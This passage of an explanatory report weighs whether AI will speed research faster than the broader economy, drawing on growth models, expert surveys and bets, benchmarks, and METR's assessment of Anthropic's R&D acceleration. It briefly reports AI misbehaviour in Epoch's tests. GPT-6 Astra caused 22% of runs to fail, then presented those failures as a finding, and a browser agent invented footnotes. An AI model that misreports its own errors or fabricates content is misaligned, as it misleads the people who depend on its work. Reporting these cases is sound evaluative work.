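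The effects of automating research alone are less certain, because only so many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automated research would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one by itself. This supports Epoch AI's view that ordinary work matters more for growth than research does.

In an economy where machines build machines, people might still be essential for what households buy, such as care, teaching and restaurant meals. The number of machines would then multiply, while consumption grew only as fast as those workers became more productive. GDP would boom because it counts new machines as output, but a nurse's pay would buy little more than before.

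Trammell and Korinek expect full automation to become profitable eventually even if robots never get cheaper, because rising wages will make it worth replacing people. This is a reason to doubt that the wider economy would lag forever, but it doesn't help much in predicting when it would catch up, since the argument would hold equally well if the change took ten years or a hundred.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

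The heads of AI companies often expect the change soon. According to Moll and Imas, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that AI could push growth to something like 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*, has suggested 30% or more. Moll and Imas accept that a standard textbook model can produce such numbers once machines replace workers. But they argue that the model does so only under five assumptions, all of which must hold:

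1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending a lot on the things that machines make.
3. Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The assumption about spending matters because statisticians weight each industry's growth by its share of spending. An industry with 20% of spending that grows by 50% in a year adds 10 percentage points to GDP growth. If its prices then collapse and its share falls to 5%, the same 50% growth adds only 2.5 points. People would spend the money they saved on things that machines can't fully supply, such as personal services or a house in a good location. The falling share of income that goes to computers suggests this has happened before.

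If AI replaced many workers and reduced their income, firms could also struggle to find buyers, which would make them reluctant to build factories. But the owners of the machines would be richer and could spend their profits on more machines, so weak consumer demand wouldn't necessarily stop growth.

Jones observes that weak links also make an economy easier to damage, because breaking one can do great harm. An AI that is superhuman at writing software might add little to total output but still help someone hack the financial system. Weak links could therefore delay AI's benefits and make some of its dangers arrive sooner.

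Moll and Imas don't need all five of the assumptions they require. In Trammell and Korinek's model, machines that build machines produce double-digit growth even if technology doesn't improve, so automated research isn't strictly necessary. It may still be necessary in practice, because nobody yet sells a robot that can do most physical work cheaply, and designing one may take a lot of research.

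Moll and Imas did not derive their baseline of 4–5% a year from a model. They call the uncertainty enormous and say they are not making a forecast, although they have bet money against growth of 15% or more in the United States through 2033. They suspect that people at AI companies see how fast their own work is changing and assume the rest of the economy will change as fast. Their argument is persuasive about the next few years, because every condition would have to be met quickly. It is weaker for the end of their ten-to-fifteen-year period, when robots could be much better.

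### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's economists have published scenarios that include growth as fast as Amodei describes. Korinek and colleagues start with how much work AI could do by 2030, then assume what share of that work firms actually use AI for and how much cheaper AI makes each task.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could help with or do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
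| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in the cost of each task | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the third. In the substantial scenario, labour receives 60% of income, and AI does 12% of labour's tasks and reduces their cost by 0.45 in logarithms, so TFP rises by about $0.6 \times 0.12 \times 0.45 = 3\%$. Most of the rest of the 8.3% rise in output comes from firms installing more computers and other equipment to do the work that AI has taken over.

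That extra investment would have to arrive quickly. Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital responds more strongly than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, because investors around the world pay for computing capacity and builders can install it in a year or two. If power supplies or planning permission took longer, the gains by 2030 would be smaller.

In the extreme scenario, annual growth reaches 15%, the top of Amodei's range. Such fast automation would be hard on office workers. Unemployment is nearly 12% in 2030, compared with 4.6% in the substantial scenario, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In the substantial scenario, the economy grows at about twice its normal rate, which is much closer to the 4–5% that Moll and Imas consider reasonable. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to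 the three scenarios.

Growth of 15% in 2030 would not necessarily last. The model ends that year. It has no robots, so AI can take over only cognitive work, which employs 62% of workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, making all of that work free would multiply output by about 1.6 if nobody changed jobs and firms added no equipment. An economy growing by 15% a year would reach that limit in just over three years. Moving displaced workers into other jobs and adding equipment would raise the limit considerably, but both take time.

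These scenarios provide little evidence about whether faster AI research would speed up the economy. In the model, research spending is a set share of GDP, so AI increases research only by making the economy bigger. As a result, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% higher in the extreme scenario than without AI. The assumed fall in the cost of each task already includes any progress from AI improving itself. More than one outside reviewer told Anthropic that it might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress, and Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound.

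Anton Korinek co-wrote one model in which automated research hardly matters by 2030 and another, the model of the six-year explosion, in which it transforms the economy soon afterwards. The models differ mainly in whether AI can automate research before other work, and whether the results of that research lead to further automation.

### How long the lag could last

The length of the lag depends mostly on how quickly the share of tasks that still need people shrinks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people did 19% of tasks in 2023, and from this we can roughly calculate how long that share would take to fall to 5%.

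| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Time until people do only 5% of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1.7%, as in American business since 1950 | 78 years |
| 4.2%, as in the computer industry since 1987 | 31 years |
| 20% | 6 years |

At the historical rate, AI research could advance quickly for decades while output grew only slightly faster than usual. Jones and Tonetti's main forecast supports a lag of that length. Moll and Imas also support a long lag, though only for the next ten to fifteen years. At the rate of the computer industry, the lag would be shorter and less pronounced, because growth would already be several times its usual rate before people had stopped doing most of the remaining tasks.

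A lag of only a few years would require automation at roughly the rate in the bottom row, about twelve times the historical rate. Davidson and colleagues describe how research could set off such a speedup, and Trammell and Korinek describe how machines could then multiply. Both mechanisms are plausible, but neither has yet produced automation at close to that speed across a whole economy. The historical rate comes from machines that engineers had to design separately for each job, so it is probably too slow for AI that can learn a new job by itself. Much of the remaining human work is physical, so the length of the lag depends more on cheap, general-purpose robots than on further gains in software.

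## Expert surveys and wagers

Most economists expect growth near the bottom of the range that these models allow, even if AI becomes extremely capable. The best evidence comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. Many of the researchers work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, or at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Two others, Basil Halperin and Phil Trammell, had worked on growth models in which output takes off.

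### Growth if AI surpasses people

The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments). The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

Karger and colleagues described three possible scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and runs robots that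 can help in any home or factory. A task counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%, against 47% for moderate and 39% for slow. They then forecast US growth, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each one in turn. The table combines company staff and policy researchers, as Karger and colleagues do in most of their results.

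| Median forecast of annual US growth | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid | Middle half of answers, 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.0–4.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 3.1–10% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2.6–5.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 3.1–7.0% |

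An economist who forecasts growth of 2.5% might doubt that AI will become very capable, or that capable AI will raise output much. The question about the rapid scenario removes the first doubt, because respondents have to assume very capable AI. The median economist still expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. This is the most direct evidence that economists expect output to lag behind AI capability.

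Karger and colleagues calculate that the extra growth would still make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than under the overall forecast. The United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001, according to a summary of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

Typical households would benefit less. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the median household to earn $100,000 in 2050 after inflation, 24% more than in 2023 but only 7% more than in the overall forecast. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71%.

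Economists most often gave slow and uneven diffusion as the reason. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected workers to use generative AI in only 24% of working hours in 2030, and in 62% by 2050. They agreed that AI's help with research had the most potential to raise growth, whereas Erdil and Barnett expect most of the gains to come from ordinary work. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh an ageing population and political trouble.

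The forecasts for 2025–29 are little help in estimating how long the economy would lag, because that period ends before AI has to reach the level described. The 2045–49 period starts at least fourteen years after AI reaches that level, so the forecasts for it suggest that the median economist expects either a very long lag or a permanently modest effect. There are no growth forecasts for the 2030s, so a respondent could have expected a boom that ended by 2045. But the income forecasts make this unlikely, because a boom in the 2030s would probably have left the median household more than 7% better off.

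### AI company staff and superforecasters

People who work on AI expected more growth than economists did, and they disagreed more with one another. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of the company staff and policy researchers expected growth of at least 10% a year in the late 2040s, while another quarter expected about 3% or less.

Their median of 5.3% is far below what some prominent people in the industry predict. Moll and Imas quote the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions like a technological singularity, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). In their overall forecast, the economists expect real GDP to be at about that level in 2050.

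The survey may have missed people who share Clark's view. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but only 147 (about 3%) finished. People who expect a singularity by 2030 may not want to spend eight hours forecasting labour statistics for 2050. The economists who took part were also younger and more often European than those invited, and only two were from the pool of very well-known economists. Reweighting the economists' answers for experience and region made little difference to the results.

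Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 13% chance. Their growth forecasts for that scenario were close to the economists', though they saw a greater chance of growth above 10%.

Tom Cunningham, lead author of the research-loop model, argued in 2025 that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how good AI will get. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29. About 84% came from individual economists' own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario was likely.

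This result depends on how wide a range of AI capabilities the word "rapid" covers. One economist might imagine AI slightly better than most workers while another imagines a superintelligence, and their disagreement about AI would look like disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues accept this possibility but think the effect is small, because respondents' written explanations suggest they understood the scenarios in similar ways.

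### Later survey rounds

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. In February 2026 the panel took a short version of the same survey. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, compared with 10% in the main study. Yet the panel economists' growth forecasts for that scenario were similar to the main study's, at 3.0% for 2025–29 and 4.0% for 2045–49. This suggests that economists can consider fast AI progress much more likely without expecting much more growth from it, though the panel consisted of different people, so the results don't prove that anyone changed their mind. The panel's computer scientists expected 5.5% growth in the late 2040s.

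By the summer, LEAP's median expert expected that if AI progress was rapid, advanced economies would grow 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The 5% comes from a mixed group of experts, so it isn't directly comparable with the economists' 3.5%.

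Polls of economists that autumn used vaguer questions. According to 冷眸 (2026), *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美*, the *Financial Times* polled 94 economists in October, and 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to get significant growth and productivity gains from AI within ten years. "Significant" could mean half a percentage point a year or five. In late November, American macroeconomists expected continued growth and thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause of the next recession, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). Their answer about the recession concerns companies' spending on AI, which can raise or lower output whether or not AI makes anyone more productive.

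### Forecasts of faster AI research

In a small 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters whether AI research would speed up and what would then happen outside the laboratories (METR, 2025).

They forecast whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace. Gains from chips and algorithms multiply in effective compute, so if a developer uses twice as much computing power and better algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold.

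The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI could beat people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' stayed at about 20%. These figures are for a very early acceleration, because the two years would have to begin by the start of 2027. They don't measure how likely the respondents thought a later one was.

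The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. Experts gave a median probability of over 18% to each of several extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. Superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%, and the gap remained when METR asked both groups to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could match people in every area, while superforecasters were divided and cited physical and technical barriers.

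The superforecasters' answers are consistent with lopsided progress but are only weak evidence for it. Energy use could grow by an extraordinary 20% a year without doubling in any one year. The survey had 18 respondents, and some of their estimates differed by several factors of ten, so another group could easily have produced different medians.

### Betting on growth

In August 2026 Moll bet $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill. The written terms, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), include two more bets, in which Andrew Ho stakes $100,000 against $25,000 from Samuel Albanie and another $100,000 against $25,000 from Tom Cohen.

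MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached in any quarter at least a year earlier. This rule excludes recoveries from recessions. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100, it would have grown by 18% without exceeding its old peak. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

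At these odds, MacAskill breaks even if the chance of such growth is $10/(10+40) = 20\%$. The bet suggests that his side thinks the chance is above 20% and Moll's side thinks it is below, but it doesn't show by how much. Someone betting on fast growth might also want better odds than their beliefs alone would justify, since $100,000 would mean less to them if a boom had multiplied their income. MacAskill has less reason to worry about this, because Moll would pay the winnings to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

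Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), written by an economist, sides with Moll. But Moll could win even if the economy changed quickly. He would still win if output per person grew by 14% a year from 2027 through 2033, which would make it 2.5 times as high by the end.

A longer wager gives the economy more time to catch up. Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the Epoch AI article on broad automation, has bet Ted Sanders that in some year before 2043, world output or energy use will exceed its previous yearly peak by more than 30%, according to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. AI research is not part of either wager's terms, so the sceptics could win because the economy lagged behind AI or because AI fell short.

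### How far to trust the forecasts

Respondents may have pictured a less dramatic scenario than the one they read. Those who departed from its wording most often assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. They would then have been forecasting growth for a world where people still did much of the physical work, which would make the 3.5% forecast easier to understand. Economists also expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030 in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the historical data shown in the survey may have kept forecasts close to past trends.

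The 14% probability also needs careful reading, because respondents forecast which of the three scenarios a panel of experts would pick as the best match for reality. The panel could pick "rapid" even if AI fell short of parts of the description. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its wording in an earlier report after critics objected to how it had presented answers to a similar question.

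No past case resembles the rapid scenario. Economists compared it with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity, but these comparisons, like Dourado's evidence from computers, may not apply to AI that can do whole jobs. Although economists know a lot about how earlier technologies spread, none has a record of forecasting growth with such AI.

Forecasts of AI capability have a poor record. In a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that standard by 2025. Both groups also thought the actual results on three other AI benchmarks were unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also found that individual forecasters did no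 better than a simple rule that extended current trends. Staying close to the trend, as the economists do, is therefore usually sensible, but it fails when the trend changes.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about physical technology. They expected machines to remove 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. If people tend to underestimate software and overestimate how fast industry can build, progress could be more uneven than they expect. However, a few questions are weak evidence of such a tendency, and carbon removal had problems of its own.

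More recent forecasts erred differently. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a survey about AI progress in 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue. Customers paid for AI sooner than forecasters expected, which is a reason to take a short lag between AI progress and economic change somewhat more seriously than the median economist does.

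## Controlled tests: research tasks against ordinary paid work

If AI really is better at research than at ordinary work, tests should show it. The fairest test would give the same AI models both kinds of work and judge the results by professional standards. Nobody has done this for a representative set of jobs. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) come closest in *GDPx*, with a benchmark that covers AI self-improvement alongside law, finance, biology and chip design. The best model scores 12%. But they deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance, because they expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from a few sectors where the best models add the most value.

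Other tests cover either research tasks or ordinary paid work. Their percentage scores are not directly comparable, because designers choose how hard to make each test. A more useful comparison is whether AI has reached the level of a competent professional in each kind of work.

### AI research with a score attached

RE-Bench, which METR built in 2024, consists of seven AI research problems, such as making a training program run faster. Humans and AI agents get the same starting solution, a machine with one to six high-end chips, and a way to check their score as they work. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents of 2024 scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents.

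Humans have probably lost that advantage. If the length of the tasks AI can complete has kept doubling every 131 days, it has grown nearly 50-fold in two years. Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, describe a similar test in which AI speeds up a program that trains a small language model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

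All of these problems are easy to check, but much of a researcher's job is harder to check. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that researchers at AI companies do. It contrasts adjusting a small model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. Existing benchmarks mostly test tasks like adjusting a small model.

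### Famous proofs

Mathematics has the best automatic check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. AI has improved at mathematics very quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

AI has also solved problems that defeated mathematicians for decades. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a version in Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is extremely hard. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers from 1859, followed in November.

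Some of these results came quickly. A research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day of work, according to *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026). *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that another Anthropic model produced a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

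It is therefore no longer plausible that AI lags in research because it can't have new ideas. But these successes don't carry over equally to other fields, even those where the work is done on a computer. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 for mathematics on Epoch's capabilities index but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A mathematician also starts with a precise statement to prove, while an AI researcher often has to work out which question is worth the computing power.

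### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, tested this harder part of the job using two good unpublished papers, so that no AI could have seen the answers. The researchers gave AI agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, then asked the original authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the authors rejected their work.

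Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge too harshly any approach that differs from their own. Even so, the agents failed at the part of the work that checkable benchmarks leave out. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* criticizes those benchmarks for the same omission. Their results had led people to speculate that self-improving AI was close. Early evidence from a different test, InnovationEval, also suggests that AI can't yet automate AI research (Owen 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

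These results fit the distinction that Cunningham and colleagues draw between narrow and broad capabilities. They also count against the expectation that research will race ahead on narrow capabilities alone. If choosing questions and interpreting results hold research back, AI research needs some of the same broad capabilities as ordinary work, and the two may have to advance together.

### Freelance projects

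The best-known test of ordinary paid work is the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes its 240 projects, which come from the freelance market and cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project. An AI agent must do the whole project by itself. It succeeds only if human evaluators find the result at least as good as a client would expect from a professional, so a nearly finished building plan counts as a failure.

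| Date | Best AI agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% (6 of 240) |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% (10 of 240) |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% (38 of 240) |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% (99 of 240) |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though the newsletter Import AI (2026) reports it as 16.1%. The November figure comes from Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which reports about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

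Some of the rise comes from better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and check its own work, but the source of the improvement makes no difference to a client. In about thirteen months, AI went from failing nearly every project to completing two in five. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI will remain poor at ordinary computer work long after it has mastered research.

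However, the projects are easier to hand over than most jobs because each comes with a written brief and all the files the worker needs. An employee often has to find out what the client wants, notice that some figures are wrong and persuade a colleague to send the right ones.

The results depend heavily on how tidy the tasks are. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark also uses realistic tasks from many occupations, but in a form that makes them quick to grade. By early 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), but the same model completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The main divide in performance in late 2025 was therefore between tidy tasks and whole projects, in ordinary work as well as in research.

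### Epoch's own jobs

Epoch AI has tried to test models on less tidy tasks by using its staff's everyday work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave AI three of his own tasks. For the first, Claude Code rebuilt the web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters, but many of the rebuilt version's predictions were badly wrong. For the second, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after about forty comments it still had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again. The third was to copy a finished article from one website to another, which takes Ho about two hours. ChatGPT's browser agent transferred the main text but made up the footnotes.

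Ho found the writing easier than building the web page, but expected AI to master the web page first. This common pattern makes people bad at guessing which parts of a job will be automated first. Ho gave AI an even chance of managing all three tasks by early 2029.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch had expanded the test to six models and 11 tasks by October. Staff graded the output against a list of things they would expect from a human colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these expectations on average. They did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that require judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about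 the models it was testing.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard for employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important results.

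Epoch drops a task from the test once AI can do it, so AI's failure on every remaining task partly reflects how the tasks were selected. Epoch had already removed a simple chart-making task, which Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets right on the first try and which Epoch now partly automates. The kind of failure is more informative, because AI failed at the same open-ended parts of research as the agents working on the two unpublished papers. Epoch is also a research organisation, so these results are at least as much evidence about research as about office work in general.

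### Why people overestimate AI's help

AI that can't do a job alone may still make people faster at it. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they had known for about five years on average. For each of 246 real tasks, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after finishing they still thought it had saved them 20%.

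AI tools have since improved so much that the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. By then, many programmers refused to work without AI or held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most, so METR considered its figures too low and decided it needed a different kind of experiment.

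The error in the programmers' estimates still matters because most evidence of faster AI research comes from researchers' own estimates. People rarely do the same task both with and without AI, so they have to guess how long it would otherwise have taken. They may also mistake saved effort for saved time, because waiting for an AI to write code is less tiring than writing it.

People also use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. An engineer who builds a chart in one hour instead of ten may report a tenfold speed-up, even if they would never have spent ten hours on it. As with the medical scientist's tasks, speeding up part of a job speeds up the whole job by less. If writing code takes a third of an engineer's week and AI makes it four times as fast, the engineer is only about 1.3 times as fast overall.

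### How far ordinary work lags behind

AI is clearly furthest ahead on digital problems where results can be checked quickly and reliably, including some in AI research. It is less clearly ahead on AI research as a whole. Among jobs that people do entirely on a computer, the gap seems to be a few years at most.

Epoch reported in February that the tasks AI could complete by looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than those in METR's main results, which mostly involve programming. An AI that can write software that would take a person five hours might manage only three to eight minutes of clicking. Both lengths were doubling about twice a year. At that rate, as a rough estimate, screen tasks would need 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about three years, to reach the current length of the programming tasks.

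AI models have since become better at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. A three-year delay would still be long enough for AI research to speed up noticeably before most office work did, but much too short for the gap between them to last decades.

A modest rise in reliability can make AI worth using. Suppose a freelance project takes a person 25 hours, checking an AI's attempt takes two, and a person has to redo every failure from scratch. At a success rate of 2.5%, using AI raises the average time to more than 26 hours. At 41.3%, the average falls to about 17 hours. If checking took ten hours, as it might for a complicated building design, AI would save almost no time even at the higher rate.

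No benchmark measures how quickly firms adopt AI, whether clients would trust its work, or who would be responsible if a building plan turned out to be unsafe. Ho was close to panic when ChatGPT's cursor hovered over the "publish" button, because one click would have sent invented footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Claude Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that this leaves out dealing with other people and the physical world, as well as most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

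The delay could be far longer for physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, but mostly in limited settings. They can do little of a nurse's work even in highly controlled settings. Robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of all job tasks, and that share will take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices keep falling at the past rate. AI could shorten that time by designing cheaper robots.

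## Records from AI companies and from the economy

Tests measure what AI can do on designed tasks, while company records and national statistics cover what people have done with it. By late 2026, AI progress at one leading company had roughly doubled in speed within a year, but the clearest effect of AI on the American economy was companies' spending on data centres.

### Anthropic's pace of progress

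The most thorough outside study of a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI.

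METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8).

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

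A later starting date for METR's comparison would probably also give a smaller speed-up. The comparison period began six months before OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering, in September 2024. Epoch AI found that such models brought a one-off jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models, so part of METR's period belongs to the slower trend.

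METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. By that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But a doubling of pace is not yet evidence of a self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic was still buying a great deal of computing power.

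Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to METR, much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. In its public August report, it said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),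 METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic has reasons both to exaggerate its speed-up and to play it down. Fortune (2026) noted that the company published its June speed-up figures and urged an industry-wide pause while preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick sees "some marketing" in those figures, along with a lot of sincere belief. On the other hand, a high figure can trigger the company's own safety rules and strengthen the case for regulating it. METR's estimate deserves more weight than Anthropic's because METR took no payment beyond free use of the company's models, although it depended on Anthropic for access.

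### Code, staff opinion and research led by AI

Most of the striking numbers from inside Anthropic measure activity, which is easier to count than progress. The figures for May and earlier come from Anthropic's June account. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports the later figures from a securities filing. The last row comes from Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development.

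| Figure | Earlier | Later | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new code that Claude writes | Under 10% before February 2025; over 80% in May 2026 | Over 90% in September 2026 | Lines of code, whether useful or not |
| Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times in spring 2026 | Over 45 times in summer 2026 | Volume of code |
| Output with AI, compared with none | | 4 times in March 2026 | The median guess of 130 staff |
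| Share of AI R&D that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |

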